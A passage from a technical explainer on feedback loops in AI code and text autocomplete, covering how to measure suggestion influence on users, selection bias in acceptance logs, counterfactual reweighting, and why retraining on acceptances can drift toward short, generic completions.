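These experiments measure text and attitudes much better than they measure willingness to accept suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues did log acceptances, and found that people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting anything, wrote about 25 per cent jointly with the model and accepted 11.5 per cent whole. People accepted more when the suggestions supported their own view. But the groups using the two models saw different suggestions, so their acceptance rates can't show whether using one model made people more willing to accept suggestions than using the other.

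A more direct measure of acceptance comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in which participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answers in about 33 per cent of trials where the system disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of trials where it agreed. Because participants answered first, the researchers knew what each person would have said without the system. Autocomplete offers its suggestion before the user has committed to anything, so the rate may be different for writing. The faces were also hard to judge, and people may defer less about their own sentences.

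### From an effect to a feedback strength

In the two-wordings example, users write A with log-odds *s* when they have no suggestions and *s* + *bh* when they do. Comparing users with and without suggestions therefore gives the product *bh*. To obtain *b*, an experimenter also needs *h*, which measures how strongly the model favoured one side.

Jakesch and colleagues also had judges label a sample of the model's suggestions, so *b* can be estimated roughly. Their favourable model made people 2.04 times as likely to argue that social media is good. If this is an odds ratio, as is usual for the kind of regression they used, the suggestions moved writers' log-odds by log 2.04, or about 0.71. The suggestions supported the intended side 86 per cent of the time when the model wrote a complete sentence, but only 62 per cent of the time when it finished a sentence the writer had begun. These rates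 correspond to log-odds of about 1.8 and 0.49, so *b* is about 0.4 using the first rate and about 1.5 using the second.

Retraining would settle quickly if *b* were 0.4 and diverge if it were 1.5. The two calculations use the same effect on writers and differ only in how they measure the model's own leaning. Both also assume that a model with no preference would have left the writing unchanged, but the experiment didn't include such a model.

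The rule for displaying suggestions matters as well. Suppose that writers behave like the people judging faces, and switch to the suggested wording with probability κ whenever it differs from the one they had in mind. If they would write A with probability *p* unaided, and the editor suggests A with probability *q*, they end up writing A with probability

$$(1-\kappa)\,p+\kappa\,q.$$

When *p* is 55 per cent and κ is 33 per cent, where the loop settles depends on how the editor chooses its suggestions. If the editor samples them from the model's probabilities, the case is the same as the earlier mixture of human and generated text, and retraining by imitation brings the model to users' own 55 per cent. If the editor always shows the more likely wording, *q* is 1 and 70 per cent of users write A, however often the operator retrains. A measured willingness to switch is therefore not enough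 to predict the outcome.

### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning users to two versions of the same model and running both at the same time. If the versions have log-odds *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> in some context, and their users write A with log-odds *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, then

$$b=\frac{u_1-u_2}{h_1-h_2}.$$

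Users' own leaning cancels out because it is the same on average in both groups. Suppose one version gives A log-odds of 0 and the other 0.2, and their users write A with log-odds of 0.2 and 0.3. Then *b* is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If an outside event raises everyone's leaning by 0.05 during the test, the users' log-odds become 0.25 and 0.35, and *b* is still 0.5.

Estimating *b* from versions this similar takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent choices between A and B in each group, the standard error of *b* is about 0.45, nearly as large as *b*. With versions at −1 and 1, the standard error falls to about 0.05. But half the users then get suggestions that fit them poorly, and people may respond differently to a large change than to the small ones that retraining normally produces. Choices by the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 choices from 50 people contain less information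 than 1,000 choices from 1,000 people.

The developer should assign model versions by person, not by request, because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the context for the next one. Programmers who work on the same files also read and copy each other's code. If they have different versions, one version also influences the other group, which makes the measured difference too small. Assigning whole teams to the same version prevents most of this but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

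Measuring how suggestions change what people accept requires a separate test. Suppose users of the old version accept 30 per cent of its suggestions and users of the new version accept 36 per cent. The new suggestions might be better, or the new version might have made people readier to accept any suggestion. To find out, the developer can show both groups the same test suggestions on the same tasks. If each group accepts 25 per cent of them, readiness has not changed. If users of the new version accept 31 per cent and the others 25 per cent, greater readiness could explain the whole rise from 30 to 36 per cent.

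Psychologists use fixed test items for similar reasons. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) has participants judge fixed lists of statements, half of them gender-biased ones from Google's autocomplete. It varies whether participants learn that the statements might come from AI, which separates the effect of the source from that of the content. In a live editor, users write different things, so a developer can't show everyone the same suggestions. Instead, a frozen third model could supply the suggestions for a small random share of requests in both groups. But the two versions may already have changed the surrounding text, so the test suggestions would be only roughly comparable.

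### Measuring the distance between models

For more than two wordings, the developer needs the general sensitivity ε, which compares the change in the data with the change in the model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, different parameters can produce the same predictions, and users normally see only a model's outputs. The developer can therefore measure the change in the model by running both versions on a fixed set of contexts and comparing their probabilities.

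One suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages two distributions and calculates how far each is from that average. Unlike the χ² divergence in the neural-network theorem, it stays finite when one model produces text that the other never would.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the divergence between word frequencies in essays before and after editing. The 86 original essays dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, and came with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. When students revised their essays, the divergence was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. When Claude Haiku revised the same essays using the same comments, the divergence averaged 0.476, and it was higher for GPT-5 mini. These figures show how far a model's wording can be from what people would have written, but not how far people would follow it.

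In an experiment with two versions, the same measure can serve for both the models' outputs and the users' texts:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{\text{distance between the texts of the two groups}}{\text{distance between the outputs of the two versions}}.$$

Two groups would write somewhat different texts by chance even if they had the same model. The developer should therefore also split the users of one version in half at random and measure the distance between the halves' texts to estimate the noise.

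Even a precise experiment measures the ratio for only one pair of models, whereas ε is the largest ratio over all pairs. Apart from measurement error, the result is therefore a lower bound on ε, but the convergence theorem needs an upper bound. This means a low ratio can't show that the theorem's condition holds, although a high one can show that it fails. The result can also be used directly in the theorem only if the developer measures distances the way the theorem does.

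### Hardt's two-step method

Hardt's two-round calculation needs no control group, because it finds *b* by dividing one update by the one before it. In the running example, the log-odds are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, so *b* = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and *s* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *bh*<sub>0</sub> = 0.2.

A real model has log-odds for many contexts at once. Let Δ<sub>t</sub> be the list of changes from model *t* to model *t* + 1, with one entry per context. If *b* is the same everywhere, Hardt's estimate is

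$$b=\frac{\langle \Delta_{t+1},\Delta_t\rangle}{\|\Delta_t\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum over contexts of the product of the two changes, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of the earlier changes. If *b* differs between contexts, the operator can instead divide the later change by the earlier one in each context. This fails where the first retraining changed nothing and is unreliable where the change was small. If training includes a penalty δ, the operator also has to multiply the ratio by 1 + δ.

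If *s* changes between the retrainings, the estimate of *b* includes that change as if it were feedback. Suppose users' leaning rises from 0.2 to 0.25 before the second retraining, perhaps because a popular style guide recommends A. The second retraining then gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 instead of 0.3. The model has moved by 0.15, so the estimate of *b* is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

| Change in *s* | Third model's log-odds | Estimated *b* | Estimated stable share of A | True stable share of A |
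|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 57% | 57% |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 60% | 60% |
| +0.05 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 69% | 62% |
| +0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | none | 65% |

If *s* rises by 0.05, only about one user in a hundred has switched from B to A for outside reasons. If it rises by 0.1, the operator would wrongly conclude that the loop has no stable point. In the first row, the estimated share is about right only by luck, because the estimate of *b* is half the true value.

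The error in *b* equals the change in *s* divided by the size of the first of the two updates, so the method gets worse as the loop settles and the updates shrink. If the operator used the second and third updates instead, the first of the pair would be 0.1, and a change of 0.05 in *s* between them would raise the estimate by 0.5 instead of 0.25. Sampling error causes the same problem. With 1,000 texts per round, the standard error in the running example is about 0.45 even if users' leanings don't change.

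Using many contexts helps if the outside changes are unrelated to the model's first update, because their effects then tend to cancel in the sum. They don't cancel when the outside changes and the update are in the same direction. For example, programmers moving to a new version of a library would favour the new function names before and after each retraining, and part of that trend would be counted as an effect of the suggestions.

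Hardt shows that successive updates can't reveal *b* without further assumptions about how *s* and *b* change. More rounds don't help if each one brings a new, unknown change in *s*. Keeping a random group of users on the old model solves the problem, because the outside change then affects both groups.

### Other methods without random assignment

An operator can also try to use ordinary logs to estimate the chance that a user writes A, given each context and prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain why data from a single model are usually not enough. If the model always makes the same prediction in a given context, the operator can't tell whether the context or the prediction led users to choose A. Logs from two successive versions contain different predictions for the same context, but using them requires assuming that nothing else relevant changed between the versions. That assumption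 is also the weak point of the two-step method.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe an approach by Lin and Zrnic, who deploy a range of models and fit a simple formula for the distribution map to the results. In the running example, the formula would be *s* + *bh*, where *s* and *b* are estimated. More data reduce the sampling error but don't correct a wrong formula. For example, if the editor shows only the more likely wording, moving *h* from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't change what users see, while moving it from −0.1 to 0.1 replaces B with A. An operator who had tried only the first change would estimate *b* as zero.

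An operator can estimate the effect of showing a suggestion by comparing suggestions just above the display threshold with those just below it. In the earlier example, the share of users who write a completion jumps from 5 to 20 per cent when its prediction crosses the threshold, so showing it probably accounts for the 15-point increase. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, assumes that contexts on the two sides are otherwise alike and that nothing else changes at the threshold. The operator must also store the suggestions that the editor hid and what people typed. The estimate applies only to suggestions near the threshold, which may influence people less than those well above it.

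An operator who has tried a model on only some users still doesn't know how everyone else will respond. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive limits on a model's error when it moves from a sample to the whole population and both react to it. They use the share of the sample that changed its behaviour to estimate the share of the population that will. In their example, a navigation company counts the drivers who changed route because of a prediction. The method assumes that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data, and that the initial sample is drawn at random from the population, which may not be true of volunteers for a test version.

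For autocomplete, it is difficult even to count the users whose wording a suggestion changed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users accept a suggestion of A. If 55 per cent of those 300 would have written A anyway, only 135 changed their wording. Others may have rejected the suggestion and still picked up its wording, as the attitude experiments suggest. The share who changed isn't enough to calculate *b*, because *b* also depends on how strongly the model favoured A.

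The direct way to measure this effect would be to deploy a series of models, each trained on the data from the one before, and record what users wrote and accepted under each. In their February 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had collected a distribution map from real deployments this way, for autocomplete or anything else. They note that collecting such data would be expensive and could be unethical in some settings, and that the data would cover only the models actually deployed.

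Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated the full loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, testing their theory of repeated retraining on image generators and on GPT-2, an early language model. A formula determines which outputs the simulated users select and how quickly their preferences move towards the model's output. Such a simulation can show what follows from a given sensitivity, but that sensitivity has to be measured in real users.

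## What do acceptance logs leave out?

Experiments that compare several live models are expensive, so operators do much of their training and testing on the acceptance logs they already have. Each entry records one user's response to one suggestion chosen by an earlier model, but not how the user would have responded to other suggestions. The recorded cases can therefore differ systematically from the cases the operator wants to learn about, a problem called selection bias.

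### Missing responses

Most completions never get a response because users never see them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports that 31 per cent of the completions JetBrains' model generates appear on screen, and that users accept 31 per cent of those. Out of 1,000 completions, users see 310 and accept about 96. JetBrains also has a classifier that sometimes blocks the call to the model, so no completion is generated.

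When a user rejects a suggestion, the log doesn't show what they would have accepted instead. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an editor extension that partly fills this gap by displaying completions from two models. When the user accepts one, the log records a preference between the two but still omits every other alternative.

Acceptance logs also usually omit the reason for a rejection. The programmer may have read the suggestion and disliked it, or may have been looking at documentation. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing when each appeared, using a list of twelve states. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 61.9 to 83.6 per cent. The programmers already knew how they had responded when they chose the labels, so the gain may be larger than an editor could achieve by detecting their state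 in advance. Even so, it suggests that acceptance depends on much more than the suggestion and the surrounding code.

Operators can measure whether users keep the text they accept. GitHub, for example, does this by counting retained characters. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* points out that longer suggestions can raise this count even if users keep the same fraction of the text. No such measurement exists for text that users never accepted.

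Autocomplete has one advantage over lending, the standard example of this problem. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, but an editor that hides a suggestion can still record what the user types. If the user types the hidden suggestion word for word, they would probably have accepted it. If they type something else, they might still have accepted it, since people often switch to wording they are offered. The typed text is therefore a complete label for training a model to imitate what users type, but only a partial label for training one to predict what they accept.

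Rajan, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete*, trained a model for Walmart's search suggestions on complete queries from sessions where autocomplete was not active. They cut each query off at a random point, turning "black leather jacket" into "black l", for example, and trained the model to rank the full query above the other candidates that the search system retrieved for the fragment. These queries are reference data because the deployed model did not suggest them.

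Rajan and colleagues measured ranking quality as the average of one divided by the right query's position. The changes below are relative to the ranker in production at the time.

| Training data | Tested on autocomplete log | Tested on general searches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autocomplete log only | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Queries typed without autocomplete | −2.7% | +1.2% |
| Half of each | +0.6% | +0.2% |

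Testing on the autocomplete log favours whatever the old ranker put at the top. A team that used only that test would have concluded that the typed queries made the model worse. The test on general searches is also biased, because it includes short or pasted queries for which people wouldn't use autocomplete. In live traffic, a model trained on the mixture improved ranking by about 1 per cent, but it replaced a simpler type of model, so the gain may not come from the data.

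### The Copilot filter study

Mozannar and colleagues used Copilot's 2022 logs to build a display filter, which is a good example of what a log can support. At the setting described earlier, the filter would have hidden 25.3 per cent of suggestions, 94.7 per cent of which programmers had rejected.

The log supports this estimate because programmers had responded to every suggestion the new filter would hide. It could not support a similar estimate for a more permissive filter, which would show suggestions the existing system had withheld.

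Acceptance logs don't show how users would have responded to suggestions the filter hid, so retraining corrects some mistakes more easily than others. If the filter shows a bad suggestion, users reject it and the next filter can learn to hide it. If it hides a good one, users can't accept it, so the log has no direct evidence of the mistake, though acceptances in similar contexts might still help correct it. A filter retrained only on the suggestions it showed can therefore become too strict and stay that way.

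Hiding suggestions also raises the acceptance rate, as it did in JetBrains' tests. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that hiding 52.9 per cent of suggestions would raise it from 22.5 to 45.6 per cent, and they expected this to be an overestimate. A direct count gives 38 per cent. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 (8.7 per cent) that they had accepted, which leaves 179 acceptances out of 471 suggestions. The published formula subtracts only about 10 acceptances because it applies the 8.7 per cent to the accepted suggestions instead of the hidden ones.

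By either calculation, the acceptance rate rises steeply, even though no suggestion has improved and programmers accept about a fifth fewer suggestions. Programmers may still be better off. If reading a suggestion takes 3 seconds and accepting one saves 12, as in the earlier example, the filter saves them 1,587 seconds of reading, while the suggestions they no longer accept would have saved them 552 seconds.

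### Reweighting an old log

Counterfactual learning uses an old log to estimate how a different model would have done. Suppose that in context *x* the old model showed suggestion *a* with probability π<sub>0</sub>(*a*|*x*), that the new model would show it with probability π(*a*|*x*), and that users accept it with probability *r*(*x*,*a*). One of the options may be to show nothing, which earns no acceptance. The new model's expected acceptances per opportunity are

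$$V=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,r(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi_0(a|x)\,\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\,r(x,a).$$

The second expression multiplies and divides by the old probability. It is now an average over data that the old model produced, so the operator can estimate it from *n* log entries:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i|x_i)}\,r_i,$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise. This is the inverse-propensity estimate, "propensity" being the probability with which the old model showed the suggestion. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) describes the ratio of new to old probabilities as a common correction for selection by an earlier policy.

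Suppose the old model showed a suggestion with probability 0.1 and the new one would show it with probability 0.5. Each logged acceptance then counts five times. If the old model showed the suggestion on 100 of 1,000 occasions and users accepted it 30 times, the estimate for the new model is 150 acceptances. The new model should get that many if it shows the suggestion 500 times and users still accept it 30 per cent of the time.

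The estimate is right on average, but the weights magnify chance variation. In the example, its standard deviation is about 27 acceptances, compared with 11 if the operator ran the new model on 1,000 occasions. If the old model had shown the suggestion with probability 0.001, each acceptance would count 500 times. About three-quarters of the time, the log would contain no acceptances and the estimate would be zero. Otherwise, it would be at least 500. The estimates would still average 150, the correct value, but a single log would be useless.

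Block, Kidambi and colleagues (2022) apply a similar correction to search suggestions in *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion*. They judge a suggested query by how easily it leads people to a relevant result, whether or not people would have chosen that query. Suppose a shopper clicked a product ranked fifth in the results, and another query would have ranked it second. If the chance of looking at a result is proportional to one over its rank, the other query scores (1/2)/(1/5) = 2.5 times as high as the original.

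Block and colleagues prove that the variance of such an estimate can be arbitrarily large unless the weights have an upper limit. If no weight exceeds *B* and the true value is *u*, the variance is at most *Bu* − *u*². Operators often cap ("clip") large weights, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

In Block and colleagues' experiment with Amazon product titles, the top suggestion scored 1.30 on average when the model was trained with the correction and 1.20 without it, on a scale where the logged query scored 1. They simulated the clicks using the same rule about rank that the correction assumed, which is the most favourable case, but they also report gains when the assumed rule was wrong.

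A doubly robust estimate reduces the variance by adding a model that predicts acceptance. The operator uses this predictor to estimate the new model's acceptances, then adds the weighted prediction errors from the log. In the example, suppose the predictor gives an acceptance rate of 25 per cent. The first step gives 500 × 0.25 = 125. In the log, users accepted 30 of the 100 suggestions, 5 more than predicted. With a weight of 5, the correction is 5 × 5 = 25, and the total is again 150. The standard deviation falls from 27 to 23, and it would fall further if the predictor distinguished contexts where users are more likely to accept from those where they are less likely to.

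Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that a doubly robust estimate is accurate if either the predictions or the assumed propensities are good. When the predictions are right, their errors average to zero, so wrong weights do little harm. The weighted errors correct bad predictions when the propensities are right.

### Thresholds and random display

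All these methods need overlap, meaning that the old model must have had some chance of showing every suggestion the new one might show. A fixed display threshold rules this out. If the editor shows a suggestion whenever its predicted chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent, the suggestion's propensity, or probability of being shown, is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. Weighting can't estimate acceptance for suggestions that were never shown, and a doubly robust method has to rely on its predictions alone for them.

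*DOLCE* (2025) notes that dropping cases with poor overlap, as operators often do, changes the population they are studying. An operator who drops the hidden suggestions can no longer find out whether the filter should have shown them.

Online advertising has the same problem, because the highest bidder always wins the auction, so the log never records how another advert would have done. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) works around this for ranked lists by using the natural variation in which items people click. This is unlikely to help with ghost text, where the editor shows one suggestion at a time and users have no list to choose from.

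If the editor samples its suggestions from the model's probabilities, the wordings may overlap even though the threshold is fixed. But the weights quickly become extreme as completions get longer. If the new model gives each of 20 tokens 1.2 times the old probability, the weight for the whole completion is 1.2<sup>20</sup>, or about 38.

The direct remedy is to show a few hidden suggestions at random and record the probability of showing them. Suppose a filter hides 250,000 suggestions a day and the editor shows a random 1 per cent of them anyway. If users accept 5.3 per cent of these 2,500 suggestions, as in the Copilot study, they accept about 130. If each suggestion takes 3 seconds to read and each acceptance saves 12 seconds, users lose a net total of about 1.6 hours a day. The test measures the acceptance rate of hidden suggestions to within about one percentage point. The operator would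 need much more data to learn which particular suggestions the filter should have shown.

Companies may be unwilling to randomize which suggestions they show. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) reports that business or performance constraints often prevent randomization in advertising auctions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* explains that JetBrains' engineers switch off their existing filters to collect unbiased labels for new ones, but that this seriously harms the user experience, so they have much less data for training the filter that checks finished completions. Showing a small random sample would harm users less, but an acceptance of a suggestion shown 1 per cent of the time would count a hundred times in an estimate for a model that always showed it.

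The operator can reduce this problem by choosing the probabilities carefully. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing uniformly at random minimizes the worst-case error if the operator knows nothing about the next model or about what users want. But uniform choice shows people many things they don't want, and it is no longer best once the operator knows something about either. For example, an editor could reveal suggestions just below the threshold more often, since the next filter is most likely to treat those differently.

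### When users respond differently to the new model

Even with perfect overlap, reweighting assumes that people will respond to the new model's suggestions as they did to the same suggestions from the old one. In the example, users accepted the suggestion 30 per cent of the time when it appeared on a tenth of occasions. If it appeared on half, they might tire of it and accept it only 24 per cent of the time, giving 120 acceptances instead of 150. They might also come to trust it and accept it more often.

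In the notation of performative prediction, the log comes from D(θ), and reweighting estimates how a new model θ′ would do on that distribution. Once the operator deploys θ′, the data come from D(θ′). Reweighting can therefore help with a round of repeated risk minimization, which holds the old distribution fixed, but it can't estimate performative risk.

In a JetBrains A/B test with about 3,500 users, the classifier that decides whether to call the model blocked about 20 per cent of requests, but completions per user fell by only 13.8 per cent. Users changed how they worked, which created about 8 per cent more opportunities for completions. An offline replay with a fixed set of opportunities would have missed this increase.

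Microsoft's teams have also found it hard to predict live results from recorded sessions. In one of their offline tests, a language model judges a new suggestion using an earlier model's suggestion in the same context and the user's response to it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares this test and four others with the results of 20 completed A/B experiments. None of the reported correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

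Candidates that did well on this test tended to cause fewer dismissals, with rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 in the two phases of the project. The correlation with retained characters was close to zero in the first phase and negative in the second. Each correlation is based on at most ten experiments, so the offline tests may be more useful than they appear here. The teams still need live experiments to choose a model.

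### Retraining only on what was shown

In October 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues proved that missing responses can mislead retraining even if the model has no influence on users. Their main example is a lender that sees repayment only for the applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels. In autocomplete, the approved applicants correspond to the suggestions the editor shows, whether or not users accept them.

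Their proof uses a simple case, which translates to a display filter as follows. Users would accept every suggestion, but 90 per cent of opportunities are in commit messages (*x* = −1) and 10 per cent in code comments (*x* = 1). The filter has one parameter θ between 0 and *B*, and it predicts acceptance with probability

$$\sigma(\theta x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}.$$

The editor shows a suggestion if this is at least one half. If the operator had responses to all suggestions, the average cross-entropy would be

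$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta})+0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta}).$$

This increases with θ, so the best permitted value is 0. The filter then predicts 50 per cent everywhere and the editor shows everything.

If the deployed θ is even slightly positive, however, the prediction for commit messages falls below one half, and the editor shows suggestions only in comments, where users accept all of them. The loss on this log is log(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>), which decreases with θ, so retraining picks the largest allowed value, *B*. If *B* is 4, the new filter predicts 98 per cent acceptance in comments and 2 per cent in commit messages. It hides nine-tenths of the suggestions, though users would have accepted every one it hides. Its loss is 0.02 on the log but would be 3.6 on all opportunities, compared with 0.69 for the filter with θ at 0.

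The distance between the two solutions is *B*, the whole permitted range, and *B* can be arbitrarily large. The example depends on a filter too simple to predict high acceptance in both places. A more flexible filter could fit the comments without lowering its prediction for commit messages. But it would still get no responses from commit messages, so if its initial prediction for them were too low, there would be no direct evidence to correct that prediction.

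Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to assume the worst about the missing responses. Suppose the operator knows that the chance of acceptance for a hidden suggestion is between *l* and *u*. Let ℓ<sub>1</sub> be the filter's loss if the user would have accepted the suggestion and ℓ<sub>0</sub> its loss if not. The expected loss changes in a straight line with the chance of acceptance, so it is highest at either *l* or *u*. For hidden suggestions, training uses a smooth function just above this maximum:

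$$\bar\ell=\ell_0+\log\!\left(e^{\,l(\ell_1-\ell_0)}+e^{\,u(\ell_1-\ell_0)}\right).$$

For suggestions that were shown, training uses the ordinary loss and the user's actual response.

In the example, suppose the operator knows nothing about the hidden suggestions, so *l* is 0 and *u* is 1. Retraining then moves θ to about 0.11 instead of 4. This is close to the right answer, but the prediction for commit messages is 47 per cent, so the editor still hides those suggestions. If a random test had shown that users accept at least a fifth of them, *l* would be 0.2. Retraining would then return θ to 0 and the editor would show everything.

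The general guarantee builds on the convergence theorem. Suppose that, with full responses, each round of retraining would multiply the distance between any two models by at most η = εβ/γ, with η below 1. If the worst-case update is always within κ of the update that full responses would give, the model eventually stays within about κ/(1 − η) of the true stable model. This distance is 2κ when η is 0.5 and 10κ when η is 0.9, so missing responses can leave the model further from the stable one when feedback is strong. κ is smaller when the editor hides fewer suggestions or the operator knows more about the hidden ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model stops changing once it is within this distance.

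Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the range between *l* and *u* by assuming a limit on how much the chance of a positive response can differ between similar cases. Responses to accepted cases then limit the possibilities for similar rejected ones. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method ended up closer to the true stable model than any alternative tested. Adding data from earlier rounds barely improved on training with the latest accepted applicants alone. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because the lender's threshold left no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants. Each applicant's true probability of acceptance was 0 or 1, but the simulation used the model's predicted probabilities instead.

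The lender can't learn the limit from accepted applicants, because applicants beyond the threshold might behave differently. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore also estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. The estimate was 0.29, nearly twice the true value of 0.15. Using this estimate left the model 0.36 from the stable point instead of 0.21, but increased its loss by only 0.001.

This assumption would be harder to satisfy in a code editor. The simulated lender described each applicant by a credit score and a group, whereas in code, changing a single character of the context can make a correct completion wrong. Unless the filter's features distinguished such contexts, the limit would have to be so loose that *l* stayed near 0 and *u* near 1.

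## Why might the loop favour short and generic completions?

A short completion contains less that can be wrong, and a generic one fits more situations, so users may accept either kind more often than a longer or more specific completion that would have helped them more. Retraining on acceptances can turn a small advantage of this kind into a large one. Choosing the suggestions users accept most often could therefore make the product worse, even if the operator knew how users would respond to every possible suggestion.

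### One line or five

Suppose each line of a suggestion is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and users accept a suggestion exactly when every line is right. They then accept an *n*-line suggestion with probability 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Lines suggested | Chance of acceptance | Expected accepted lines |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.54 |
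| 4 | 41% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 33% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 26% | 1.57 |

The operator can maximize the acceptance rate by always suggesting one line, however good the model is. But to maximize the expected number of accepted lines, it should make longer suggestions as the model improves. If each line is right with probability *q*, going from *n* lines to *n* + 1 multiplies the expected number by *q*(*n* + 1)/*n*, which is above 1 as long as *n* is less than *q*/(1 − *q*). The best length is therefore four or five lines when *q* is 0.8, and nine or ten when *q* is 0.9.

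Short suggestions can be better for users. If the editor offers each new line as soon as the user has dealt with the last, five one-line suggestions supply four correct lines on average, compared with 1.64 from a block of five. But the user has to stop five times instead of once. If each stop takes *c* seconds and each accepted line saves *w* seconds, splitting the block helps only when 2.36*w* is more than 4*c*, or when *w* is more than about 1.7*c*.

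In practice, lines are not independent, and people accept suggestions that are partly wrong. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) describes a tool for writing automation scripts that suggests about six lines at a time on average. Users accepted 65.9 per cent of its suggestions, which in the simple model would require each line to be right 93 per cent of the time. The acceptance rate falls to 49.1 per cent when it excludes suggestions that users accepted but then deleted or heavily rewrote.

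Longer suggestions can also contribute a disproportionate share of the accepted text. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar et al., 2024) reports that multi-line suggestions at Meta made up 16 per cent of displayed suggestions but accounted for 42 per cent of accepted characters. On average, each displayed multi-line suggestion therefore yielded about 3.8 times as many accepted characters as a single-line one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the editor offered multi-line suggestions only in certain places, such as the end of the function the programmer was writing.

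### Scoring the beginnings of correct solutions

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict acceptance would favour short suggestions. They trained it on Copilot's logs, using only numerical representations of the prompt and the suggestion. They then took correct solutions to the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a standard test of code generation, and had the model score every prefix of each solution as a possible suggestion. Since every prefix came from a correct solution, a low score for a long one could not reflect a mistake in the code.

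When the prompt contained only the docstring, which describes what the function should do, the highest-scoring beginnings of the solution were spread almost evenly over all lengths. When the prompt also contained one to three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring beginning ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, compared with about 33 if the spread were even. For at least 40 problems, the first token alone scored highest. An editor that showed the highest-scoring candidate would often have offered a single token even when the whole correct function was available.

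Mozannar and colleagues caution that the model learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown, which may have been short. The numerical representations may also have introduced a bias that a fine-tuned language model would not have. The experiment involved only one round of scoring, so it shows what an acceptance model can favour but not how much retraining would shorten suggestions.

### How a small advantage compounds

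A generic completion such as "Thanks for the update" can gain ground through retraining even if users get little from it. Suppose the model samples its suggestions from its own probabilities, and the operator trains each new model only on the ones users accepted. If users accept completion *x* with probability *a*(*x*), the new model gives it the probability

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,a(y)}.$$

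Each round multiplies a completion's probability by its acceptance rate and rescales the results to add up to 1. If users accept generic completions 40 per cent of the time and specific ones 30 per cent, the odds of a generic completion grow by a third every round. If generic completions start with a 10 per cent share, they reach about 66 per cent after 10 rounds and 97 per cent after 20.

Each round adds log(4/3), or about 0.29, to the log-odds of a generic completion. This is the two-wordings recursion with *b* equal to 1, which has no stable point short of the extreme. Using rejections in reinforcement learning doesn't prevent this outcome. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a generic completion earns 0.15 on average and a specific one 0.05, so full optimization would lead directly to generic completions.

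Suppose an accepted generic completion saves one second and an accepted specific one saves four. Over the 20 rounds, the acceptance rate rises from 31 to nearly 40 per cent, while the average time saved per suggestion falls from 1.12 seconds to 0.42. An operator who tracked only the acceptance rate would think the model was steadily improving.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setting, users see *K* outputs from the current model and keep one, choosing output *x* with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup>, where *r* measures preference. The next model trains on the kept outputs. As *K* grows, the update approaches the formula above, with *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup> in place of the acceptance rate.

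They show that retraining raises the average of *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup> by an amount that depends on how much this quantity varies between outputs. The process stops only when all remaining outputs are equally popular, and its limit is the original model restricted to its most popular outputs. For autocomplete, the same argument shows that each round raises the average acceptance rate by exactly the variance of the rate across completions divided by its mean.

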